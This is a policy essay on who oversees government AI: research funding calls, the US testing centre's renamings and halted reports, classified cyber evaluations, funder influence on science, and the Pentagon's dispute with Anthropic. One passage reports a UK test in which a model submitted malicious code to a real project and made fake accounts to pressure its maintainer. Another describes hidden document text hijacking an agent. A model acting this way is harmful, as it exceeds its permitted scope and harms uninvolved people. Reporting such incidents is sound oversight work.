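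Another control challenge is to enforce "authorized bounds". How much this helps citizens depends on who sets the bounds. If Congress forbids an agency to search Americans' messages without a warrant, a system that enforces that limit on the agency's own staff would protect citizens more reliably than a policy manual. The same technology protects only a commander's plans if the commander sets the limits and can change them at will.

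The third control challenge is about AI that conducts research and experiments by itself. Burnham's warning in November was largely about such AI. Research that kept these systems under control would benefit citizens, whatever those citizens thought of the Pentagon.

Assurance partly answers Khlaaf and Myers West's objection to general tests of ability, because the new question is whether a system can be trusted "for a particular mission as conditions change". It does not settle their other objection, about who decides how much risk is acceptable.

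Accountability remains in the second cycle as "causal accountability", paired with detecting failures early and correcting them. It still seems to mean finding out what went wrong inside a system. Provenance, the most promising subject for use in court, no longer has its own challenge, though researchers could study it under assurance or causal accountability.

### CLARA and NSF's earlier programme

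Through its CLARA programme (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), DARPA has also funded a kind of AI that would suit overseers well. It combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a computer derives conclusions from explicit rules, and is meant to support its conclusions with logical proofs that people can follow. Such a proof would explain one conclusion, whereas ARIA's researchers want to prove that a whole system meets its specification. If the benefits system worked this way, each refusal would come with the rules and facts behind it.

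The court would still have to get the proof from the ministry. But CLARA shows that a defence agency can have its own reasons to fund AI that people can check, because a commander who risks lives by following a recommendation wants to know where it came from. The interests of commanders and courts differ mainly over whether the commander should have given the order.

In 2023, NSF launched an AI safety programme without a military partner. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme supported by Open Philanthropy, funded research on learning systems whose safety could be established with high confidence. NSF ruled out work that would improve safety only as a side effect of better performance on ordinary tasks. Several AI Forge challenges, by contrast, require researchers to preserve mission performance while making a system safer. A method that made an AI much safer but noticeably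 slower would have fitted the 2023 programme well, but would struggle under AI Forge's call for corrections that don't disrupt operations at all.

The civil programme studied whether systems are safe, and it was not designed around overseers either. One of its grants could have made the benefits system more dependable without giving the court any new way to examine it. Moving AI Forge to a civilian agency would probably loosen its tie to missions, but somebody would still have to ask for tools that courts and auditors can use.

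### Should a defence call serve overseers?

A defence research agency exists to give the armed forces better technology, so people don't generally expect its programmes to serve judges. One reason for DARPA not to build tools for checking the Pentagon is that the Pentagon, as the funder, might neglect the abuses it least wanted anyone to find. Open licences would let auditors inspect the code, but wouldn't show them which questions the funder had chosen not to study.

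It is fairer to expect more from NSF, an independent civilian agency with a much wider remit. Its assistant director Erwin Gianchandani said in the agency's launch statement that AI Forge would benefit national security and, ultimately, "all Americans", and that it would link university research to use cases from the intelligence community. As co-leader, NSF could have asked for a use case from Congress's auditors too.

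DARPA's broad ambitions make the narrow view of its job less convincing. It tells AI companies that they can help shape the "verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI systems by joining, and in its June report it predicts that AI Forge's innovations will help define how the country builds, deploys and trusts AI for decades. If that happens, civilian agencies will buy systems whose logs, tests and explanations follow designs made for military operators. An auditor at the benefits ministry would then depend on choices made at a workshop to which nobody in that line of work was invited, as far as the published list shows.

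## Who sees government test results and whom the testers answer to

An auditor who cannot examine an AI model may still be able to rely on someone else's test, if she can read the results. Government testers see more of the newest models than almost anyone outside the companies that make them, but the American testing centre has published few reports on individual models.

### Three names in three years

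The Commerce Department created the centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Joe Biden's instructions. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its job was to develop standards for transparent, robust and reliable AI, assess risks and publish safety benchmarks. It tested models jointly with its British counterpart and released draft safety guidance to the public.

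In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". Yet most of the tasks he gave the centre concerned national security. It was to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI, compare American systems with foreign ones, and work with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Transparency was no longer among its aims, but Lutnick put the centre in charge of unclassified evaluations, which it could in principle publish.

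By March 2026 the centre had five focus areas, which NIST (2026) listed in a set of slides:

- spreading AI through the US economy
- shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition between the United States and China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

A test that exposed a serious fault in a popular American model would help with secure deployment but could hurt sales at home and abroad. There is no public evidence that the centre has softened a result for this reason, but its superiors would have a motive to ask it to do so.

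According to the slides, CAISI shares its test results confidentially with the leading AI companies, which give it early access to their models and permission to attack them. CAISI also chairs TRAINS, a taskforce whose members include the National Security Agency, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. One of the taskforce's goals is to distribute findings to national security agencies for use in their own work. The slides do not mention sending findings to Congress or the courts.

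TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that President Trump ordered agencies in late September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". CAISI then became CAISSI, its third name. The mandate had changed when it took its second name, and NIST kept that 2025 list of tasks almost word for word under the third. By then, however, the White House had moved an important part of the testing elsewhere.

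### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

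A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, which might include companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement.

The Commerce Department, which had run the main testing programme, is only consulted in the new process, through the director of NIST. Agencies can share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't provide for telling Congress or the public. A standard clause prevents anyone from suing the government to enforce the order.

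CAISI's evaluations were unclassified unless someone gave a reason for secrecy. The NSA's are classified from the start, so outsiders would have lost access to some results even if nobody had told CAISI to stop publishing. The NSA is also an unusual examiner because it both defends government networks and collects foreign intelligence. A model that is good at breaking into computers is a danger to those networks and a possible tool for the agency's spies.

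In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. Liu proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. Their assessors could catch technical errors without publishing secrets, but because they work under contract to the Pentagon, they would be weaker judges of whether the Pentagon was misusing the results.

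### What stopped and what continued

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI would continue to test models and share results within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources.

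In November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* said the centre had "stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, because several kinds of publication continued.

| Kind of work | After the reported instruction |
|---|---|
| Testing models | Continued |
| Reports on the cyberattack abilities of Chinese models | Continued |
| Findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models | Reportedly missing from the latest reports |
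| Reports on named American models | Apparently paused |
| Guidance on how to test AI | Continued |
| Benchmarks developed with companies | Continued |

On 23 July CAISI and UK AISI published a joint report on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The testers also gave each model 41 known weaknesses in browser software to exploit. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, but the leading American models did in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

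The report therefore names the weaker attacker and leaves the stronger ones anonymous. National pride could explain this, but so could confidentiality, since CAISI tests American models under agreements with their developers and probably had no such agreement with Moonshot. The imbalance also predates the pause, as CAISI had already published evaluations of Chinese models, covering DeepSeek's in September 2025 and May 2026 and an earlier Kimi model from November 2025. The instruction may have done more to prevent a series of reports on American models than to end one.

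The missing findings on propaganda are harder to explain, because knowing that a chatbot avoids certain subjects or repeats a party's slogans would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly dropped this material from its latest evaluations.

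CAISSI's guidance also remains public. On 24 November it released *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people could do without it. Anyone can comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). CAISSI has also issued advice on handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI. An auditor can use such guidance to judge whether a company's test was any good, but she can't learn from it how a particular model performed.

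Scale AI, a company that works with CAISSI, published the chemistry benchmark, DualChem, on 28 October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject, and the benchmark has 600 questions whose answers could help with either legitimate or harmful work. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the test data private to prevent models from learning the answers, so outsiders can read its findings but cannot easily check them.

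### Reasons to keep results secret

A detailed report on a model's hacking abilities might show criminals which model to jailbreak, which weaknesses it found and how it exploited them. According to Gizmodo, the instruction to CAISI came as concern grew that advanced models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the government learns about a dangerous model first, it can also help hospitals, banks and utilities fix their systems before attackers get access. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* presents early access partly as a way to strengthen cybersecurity.

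Publishing a test can also ruin it. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, doing well on familiar questions without becoming more capable or safer in general. Companies may also stop cooperating if testers publish everything. CAISI depends on them for versions of models without safeguards and, under the agreements that NIST (2026) describes, for testing in classified settings, and it could not compel them to provide either.

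These are good reasons to withhold exploit code, test questions and perhaps some exact scores, but weaker reasons to hide that a test took place or whether the model passed. In spring 2026, UK AISI published results that named the American model it had tested, Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful model that Anthropic had initially released to only a limited group. According to AppSec Adventures' summary, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step simulated network attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. CAISI and UK AISI later used the same simulation to test Kimi K3.

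Members of both parties in Congress have asked for more openness. The Associated Press dated their questions to August, but Republican senator Ted Budd had already written to the White House on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported a role for the NSA and asked officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. His argument is mainly about competition, but granting his request would also make more results public.

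On 4 August, a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked more broadly how the administration decides when to limit access to a model, as MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026) reported. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. An annex would let Congress check the sensitive details while the public read the standards.

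Khanna followed on 13 August with questions about the removal of CAISI's directors, the blocked reports, and why the centre had taken down documents about its testing agreements with companies. Both he and Budd cited press coverage for the halt in publication, so they seem to have learned about it from journalists, even though Congress has far more power than a journalist to find out what an agency is doing.

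### Closer to the White House

The centre had no permanent director when the Associated Press published its account on 8 November. In April officials had removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. Khanna wrote that the White House had reportedly forced out both men, but the Associated Press said Fall had resigned. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became the centre's acting director.

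In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA. If the reports are accurate, the three would answer to an official who had told the centre to stop publishing.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals. An informal arrangement is harder to oversee than a formal one because outsiders cannot look up who may give the testers orders, and an instruction to soften a report could be given by phone.

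A reasonable argument for bringing the testers closer to power is that they cannot protect the public if decision-makers ignore them. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI had apparently done its testing days earlier, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that CAISI's work had little influence on the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser, were among those competing to influence it. A White House official told The Information that the move would bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions about AI and address problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department.

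Supporters also hope that greater prominence would bring more money. Transformer estimated the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting its usual $10 million and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It estimated that UK AISI had almost six times as much. The Associated Press, which left out the loan, put the centre's budget at one-eighth of UK AISI's. Both comparisons imply a British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

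Critics fear that the White House could use its influence over the testers to change their findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to shape policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, said the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this approach overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing would have if companies also set up their own evaluations or hired outside firms.

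The evidence indicates that officials restricted publication and then sought more direct control over the testers. That is worrying, but the Associated Press did not report that anyone had altered a finding, and the restrictions don't show that any published CAISI result is false.

Testers' independence depends more on whether the head of government can stop them from publishing their findings than on how close they are to that leader. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the British prime minister on AI. Such closeness does not by itself make testers less independent, because a tester can brief the head of government and still publish the same findings.

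### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI answers to a minister. It still published uncomfortable results after its move from "safety" to "security" in 2025. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a cyber test with internet access and some safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI described the incident that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and said no harm had resulted.

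The report reflected badly on the testers as well as the model, because their experiment had reached a stranger's project. UK AISI also reran the scenario and found that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Publishing this is good evidence that a security institute inside a ministry can be candid, but it is not conclusive. Anthropic also knew about the incident and published its own assessment that month, so a cover-up would have been difficult.

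British ministers may find it easier than American ministers to be candid about test results, because many of the models that UK AISI writes about come from foreign companies. A bad result for Anthropic does a British minister little harm. AISI has also published results on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Finding a serious fault in an AI system that a British ministry was using on claimants would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

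People in both countries can read both institutes' reports and whatever companies choose to disclose. Americans can therefore learn about some American models from the British government when their own government does not name them. But people cannot learn how safely their government uses AI from either institute's reports on commercial models. A model may perform well in a laboratory and still treat benefit claimants in one district unfairly because of the instructions a ministry gave it.

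According to NIST, CAISI agreed in 2026 to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, with evaluations during federal purchasing for USAi, a government AI platform. Suppose such a test found that hidden text in an uploaded document could take control of an AI agent that a benefits agency wanted to use. The agency could fix the problem, choose another model or accept the risk. If it accepted the risk and nobody published the result, a claimant harmed by an altered document might never learn that officials had been warned.

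### How to tell whether officials changed a finding

An overseer cannot tell that a report is missing without knowing that the test took place. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations does not show which models it tested, which tests it repeated or which results it withheld. A useful register would list every test from the day it began, with the model's version, the test's purpose and the person who requested the test. Sensitive entries could stay classified, as long as a congressional committee or an auditor outside the White House could read them.

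Detecting changes to a report requires a copy of what the testers originally wrote. The testers could deposit the finished report with an outside auditor before any political official saw it. They could also publish its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits even one word. The hash would not reveal the report's contents, but an auditor could later use it to prove that a copy of the original was genuine, then compare that copy with the published version.

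The comparison would show what had changed but not why, so the record would also need to name whoever ordered each change and include the reason they gave. For example, NIST released its online report on Kimi K3 on 23 July and updated it on 12 August, but did not explain on the page what changed. A reader cannot tell whether the update corrected a typing error or was a political edit.

A series of such records would reveal more than any single one. If officials removed working exploits from reports on every company's models, security would be a convincing explanation. If they removed failures by American companies but left in similar failures by Chinese ones, or withheld a report until after a model's release without giving a reason, it would look much more like they were protecting an industry. British scientists' participation in the joint report on Kimi K3 is already a partial safeguard,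 because they could object if an American official misrepresented the results.

Even simple differences in the reported results of government tests are currently hard to interpret. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing new, or it may have reported problems that the companies kept confidential.

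## Whether funders' aims change what scientists study

The wording of a call for proposals matters to citizens only if it changes what research gets done. That can happen because scientists switch to the funder's topic or because the money goes to people who were already working on it. AI Forge has no published results yet and the Alignment Project's grants are less than a year old, so the best evidence comes from sciences that governments have funded for longer.

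### Physics and the American military

The military supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in the United States in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Kaiser (2020), in *Physics in the 20th Century*, takes these figures from the historian Paul Forman, who argued in 1987 that such funding had redirected American physics towards applied work. Forman thought that even in basic science, new research grew mostly out of military technology, and that working closely with military planners changed what physicists valued. He called the effect "distorting", and historians were still arguing sharply over it decades later, according to an essay in Berfrois.

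Another historian, Daniel Kevles, describes the same period more favourably. His *Cold war and hot physics* describes physics flourishing from 1945 to 1957, when defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science. The growth included high-energy particle physics, which has few obvious military uses, as well as microelectronics, which the armed forces badly wanted. Physicists also gained access to the White House through a Science Advisory Committee created in 1951. On this view, physicists largely kept their intellectual independence and had more to study than before.

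To call military funding "distorting" is to assume that physics would have developed differently without it. Nobody can observe how, because hardly any American academic physics went on without military money. Without the military, a larger share of physics might have been basic research, but there would probably have been much less physics altogether. Even in Kevles's account, physics became part of a national security research network, so the two historians disagree less about whether the military influenced physics than about whether that influence did harm.

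### The Navy and the deep sea

The historian Naomi Oreskes concluded from detailed case studies that the US Navy's patronage had affected the content of oceanography. Watkins and Ohnesorge report this in their review of her book, and both the review and the book are titled *Science on a Mission*.

After the Second World War the Navy expected to fight in the deep sea, and it put unprecedented money and logistical support into physical oceanography and marine geophysics. Oreskes argues in *Science on a Mission* that this support created important areas of knowledge and lasting areas of ignorance. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* gives the giant squid as an example. Scientists began diving in the submersible Alvin in the 1960s, at first on Navy-funded research, but nobody photographed a live giant squid underwater until 2004.

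Oreskes's book also describes a partnership that *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls fruitful, and many oceanographers would have had no ship without it. The damage came from neglect, which is hard to notice from inside a field. An oceanographer could publish accurate work on the seabed for thirty years while nobody looked for the squid. Similarly, a security agency could pay for excellent research on keeping AI agents within their operator's limits while nobody works out how a benefits claimant could prove that those limits were unlawful.

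### The price of a new topic

Historians cannot observe what scientists would have studied during the Cold War without Navy funding. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) came closer to an experiment, using records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Myers measured how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's research.

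NIH lets many scientists propose their own subjects, but it also issues targeted calls for applications. Each call sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. The data covered 453 of these calls, along with the scientists' applications and publications.

Myers first measured how far each call was from a scientist's earlier work, using software that scores the similarity of two texts. Every topic the texts share raises the score, and rarer topics raise it more. In each text, a topic's weight is proportional to 1/√f, where f is how often the topic occurs across the whole literature. The software multiplies the two weights, so a shared topic's contribution to the score is proportional to 1/f. If everything else is equal, a topic that is a tenth as common adds ten times as much.

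He then looked at which scientists applied for which grants. If scientists apply for a small funding call close to their own work but ignore a much larger one further from it, the difference in funding indicates how much potential money they will give up to avoid changing direction. His model also accounted for the number of competitors, since a large grant is worth less to an applicant who is unlikely to win it.

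Moving a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity took a fourfold increase in expected funding, which NIH could achieve with grants four times as large or, in principle, with odds of winning a grant four times as good. The working paper's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost at an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a small change. Myers's appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* gives the example of a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. For her, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between moving on to a dengue vaccine in the same animals and moving on to a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Myers (2019) explained in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that a scientist would want to expect about $4 million before changing her work by 30%, which is much more than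 any common NIH grant provides.

A call's closeness to scientists' earlier work affected their decisions far more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

Myers also tested whether winning changed what scientists later published. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

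A funding call therefore works mainly by selecting among researchers who already work close to its subject, so DARPA is unlikely to turn an expert on courtroom evidence into a specialist in drone defence. But if none of its challenges fit her work, she gets no money, while a colleague who already works on drones can hire two more students. Over several rounds, this could change a field considerably even if no one changes topic.

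Targeted calls can also fill gaps in research. NIH staff told Myers that they used them where the agency had no active grants, and the director of its mental health institute said they helped open up neglected fields. Congress also had some influence over the calls. When it asked for research on Zika during the 2016–17 outbreak, NIH included a Zika vaccine in a much broader call on dangerous pathogens. Steering may be worth its extra cost, because Myers found that targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists.

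### Topics set by the Air Force

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) examines a US Air Force programme that funds research and development at small companies. The Air Force traditionally chose very specific topics, such as an electrically conductive replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added an open competition in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

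In both competitions, three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the budget determined how many of the top-ranked companies won. A company just above the cutoff is much like one just below it, so the researchers could attribute later differences between them to the award. They had records of more than 21,000 proposals. Their main comparison used 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before.

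| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Size relative to the average | Effect of winning an agency-set award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the programme | Up 11.4 percentage points | 69% | No increase |
| Venture capital investment | Up 12 points | 178% | No increase |
| Any patent | Up 8.9 points | 79% | No increase |
| Highly original patent | Up 7 points | 194% | No increase |
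| Another award from the same kind of programme | No effect | – | Increase |

The open awards did better even though they were worth about $50,000 each in the first phase, compared with $150,000 for the agency-set ones. The open competition attracted younger companies with fewer defence contracts, but that does not explain the whole difference. The gap remained large among 507 companies that had applied to both competitions, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*. Among the agency-set topics, winning an award also increased patenting more when the topic was less specific. Howell and her colleagues think companies in the open competition could offer technologies that the military did not know about or had not thought of using.

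The study is good evidence that the wording of a call for proposals affects what the same applicants produce. It is weaker evidence about citizens' interests, because the Air Force measured success by whether the military bought more technology and investors backed the companies. Even when applicants could propose anything, they tried to propose something the Air Force would buy. Anduril, which makes military hardware and software, won its first government contract through an open call in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in contracts by the end of 2023.

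University researchers usually have nothing to sell to the Air Force, so they may use such freedom differently from companies. Agencies set AI Forge's challenges, but these are far broader than a request for paint, and the results for less specific topics suggest that this breadth should help.

### Anthropologists and the Minerva programme

The Minerva Research Initiative resembles AI Forge more closely than the Air Force scheme does. It was a Pentagon programme that paid universities for unclassified research, and NSF helped review some of the proposals. The Pentagon started it in 2008 to support social science on subjects that could affect national security in trouble spots (*Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants*, 2025).

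Anthropologists objected almost at once. The American Anthropological Association wanted scholars to study the roots of terrorism and violence, but it warned that Pentagon funding could create a conflict of interest and weaken peer review. It asked the government to fund the work through civilian agencies such as NSF instead. Other anthropologists feared that scholars hoping for another grant would avoid criticising American foreign policy.

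The Pentagon agreed to run a joint competition with NSF but also kept running one of its own. NSF's reviewers could choose good proposals over bad ones, which addressed one of the association's worries. But reviewers can only rank the proposals they receive, and scholars whose questions did not fit the Pentagon's interests had little reason to apply.

The calls also favoured some methods over others. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, examined 7,187 Pentagon calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, including Minerva's. In many years, Minerva listed better quantitative methods as its first topic. Its 2013 call described such methods as "more consistent and reproducible" than qualitative ones. This preference put many anthropologists at a disadvantage, because they often work by living among the people they study. By 2022, Minerva acknowledged in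 its call that quantitative work might not represent people's lives accurately.

The Minerva programme was small. *Former Pentagon Minerva Initiative Researcher Compares Conservative Narratives to Foreign Propaganda*, a Foundation for Freedom Online article hostile to Minerva, reports that the programme began with $50 million over five years and later had $20 million to $22 million a year. According to the website Free Government Information, the social science projects that the Pentagon eventually cancelled included studies of climate hazards in the Sahel and of migration from Central America and West Africa. Such research could be useful to people in those regions as well as to the Pentagon.

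In 2020 the Trump administration proposed ending Minerva's main source of funding and stopping 23 projects early (Redden, 2020, Inside Higher Ed). Supporters argued that the programme built connections between social scientists and the military, while critics worried about how Pentagon funding had shaped some areas of social science. Minerva survived, but in March 2025 the Pentagon scrapped its whole social science portfolio. More than 90 studies stopped, and the Pentagon said future research must address needs "to develop and field advanced military capabilities", according to *Pentagon abruptly ends all funding for social science research* (sottvi.news).

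Evans (2025), one of the researchers affected, lost three Defense Department projects. One of them, paid for by the Army, was about AI policy.

In 2008, the anthropologists worried mostly about how Pentagon money would affect the scholars who took it. Nobody has shown that Minerva's scholars reached conclusions to please the Pentagon, or that they would have chosen other subjects without its money. But the Pentagon did end a line of research when its leaders decided that the work no longer served the military. A team building AI audit tools on a defence grant would face the same risk, and the civilian agency that helped review its proposal might not be able to save the grant.

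### Pentagon calls and the rise of deep learning

Widder and his colleagues argue that the Pentagon and AI researchers enlist each other. Even calls for basic research mention military aims. The 2024 call for one prestigious fellowship invited "blue sky" ideas but required them to relate to long-term national security needs. In 2016, its neuroscience topic included using brain-machine interfaces to help soldiers recover from traumatic brain injuries. In later calls, the interfaces were meant to link soldiers with AI systems.

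Academics also influenced the Pentagon's funding calls, which tended to include new techniques shortly after they became fashionable in academia. One revision of a Minerva call even changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm.

Researchers pursued deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, despite the Pentagon's doubts. In 2017 and 2018, some of the Pentagon funding calls that Widder and his colleagues read cited its "crippling fragility", and several excluded it altogether. Technology companies put a great deal of money into the research, and within a few years the Pentagon was treating AI's advance as inevitable. A physicist in 1954 would have found it much harder to ignore the military's preferences.

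This evidence comes from funding calls rather than grants. The researchers interpreted selected passages and did not measure how common each pattern was. The calls can show what the Pentagon wanted, but the deep learning example suggests that it did not always get it.

### Who else pays for alignment research

No government pays for nearly all alignment research, as the military once did for academic physics, so a government's preferences should be easier for researchers to escape. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, the Alignment Project has about £21 million excluding OpenAI's contribution, and AI Forge has $40 million. Together they have roughly $147 million, at about $1.33 to the pound. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has given more than that to a single organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million.

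The comparison is rough. Charities and other companies put up some of the Alignment Project's remaining £21 million, some of the three programmes' work is not alignment research in the narrow sense, and the programmes spend their money over different periods. The total also leaves out research by governments' own staff. UK AISI's budget is between $80 million and $90 million a year, but much of that goes on testing. AI companies do not publish what they spend on their own alignment researchers, so outsiders cannot work out the state's exact share.

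The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024 alone, about twelve times the three programmes' combined total. If it put a tenth of that into alignment, it would outspend all three combined.

Private money makes it easier for a researcher to turn down a security agency, but money for in-house staff, like Resolution's, does not replace a public call. A company has little reason to help a court examine the ministries that buy its products, and a charity worried about AI escaping human control may have other priorities. Accountability research could therefore be underfunded even if there are many funders.

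### What carries over to alignment research

Oceanographers depended on the Navy partly because it had the ships and submersibles. Alignment researchers often depend on others for access to the newest closed models and the computing power to study them. Companies control the models, but governments can negotiate access or pay for the computing. An academic may follow a funder's agenda to get that access even when the grant is modest.

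Myers's estimates of how much money it takes to change what biomedical scientists study probably do not apply to alignment researchers. The Alignment Project had at most £27 million for its 60 grants, or about £450,000 per grant. It had more than 800 applicants, so the average expected value of an application was less than £34,000, which would be unlikely to persuade a biomedical scientist to change topics. But a biomedical scientist who changes topics may have to replace pieces of laboratory equipment that cost over $100,000 each, while a computer scientist moving from one alignment problem to another mostly has to learn new methods. The same money may therefore have more effect on what alignment researchers study, although nobody has measured how much.

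The temporary effects that Myers found may also matter more in AI. In four or five years, several generations of models can appear, and agencies can build their systems around whatever monitoring tools exist at the time. An agency such as a benefits ministry could keep using those tools even after researchers return to their old interests.

UK AISI could test some of this by comparing what the 60 winning teams and the 41 unsuccessful teams on its shortlist published before and after the decision, as Myers did with NIH applicants. This would help show whether the grants changed what the teams studied. With so few teams, the comparison could detect only a large effect, and it would miss anyone who read the call and decided not to apply.

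## Whose instructions governments want AI to follow

Calls for proposals describe what a government hopes researchers will invent, but when a government buys a finished model or decides which models a company may offer the public, it has to specify what the model must do and who may set limits on it. Court records from the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic contain unusually detailed evidence of one such demand.

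### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave its commercial customers, according to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. Those two limits were already in place when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

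That autumn, during talks about a new Pentagon AI platform, officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department shut a supplier out of its systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential.

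Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even if unrelated to the military. The formal designations came on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here."

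### Two statutes, two results

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. In April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

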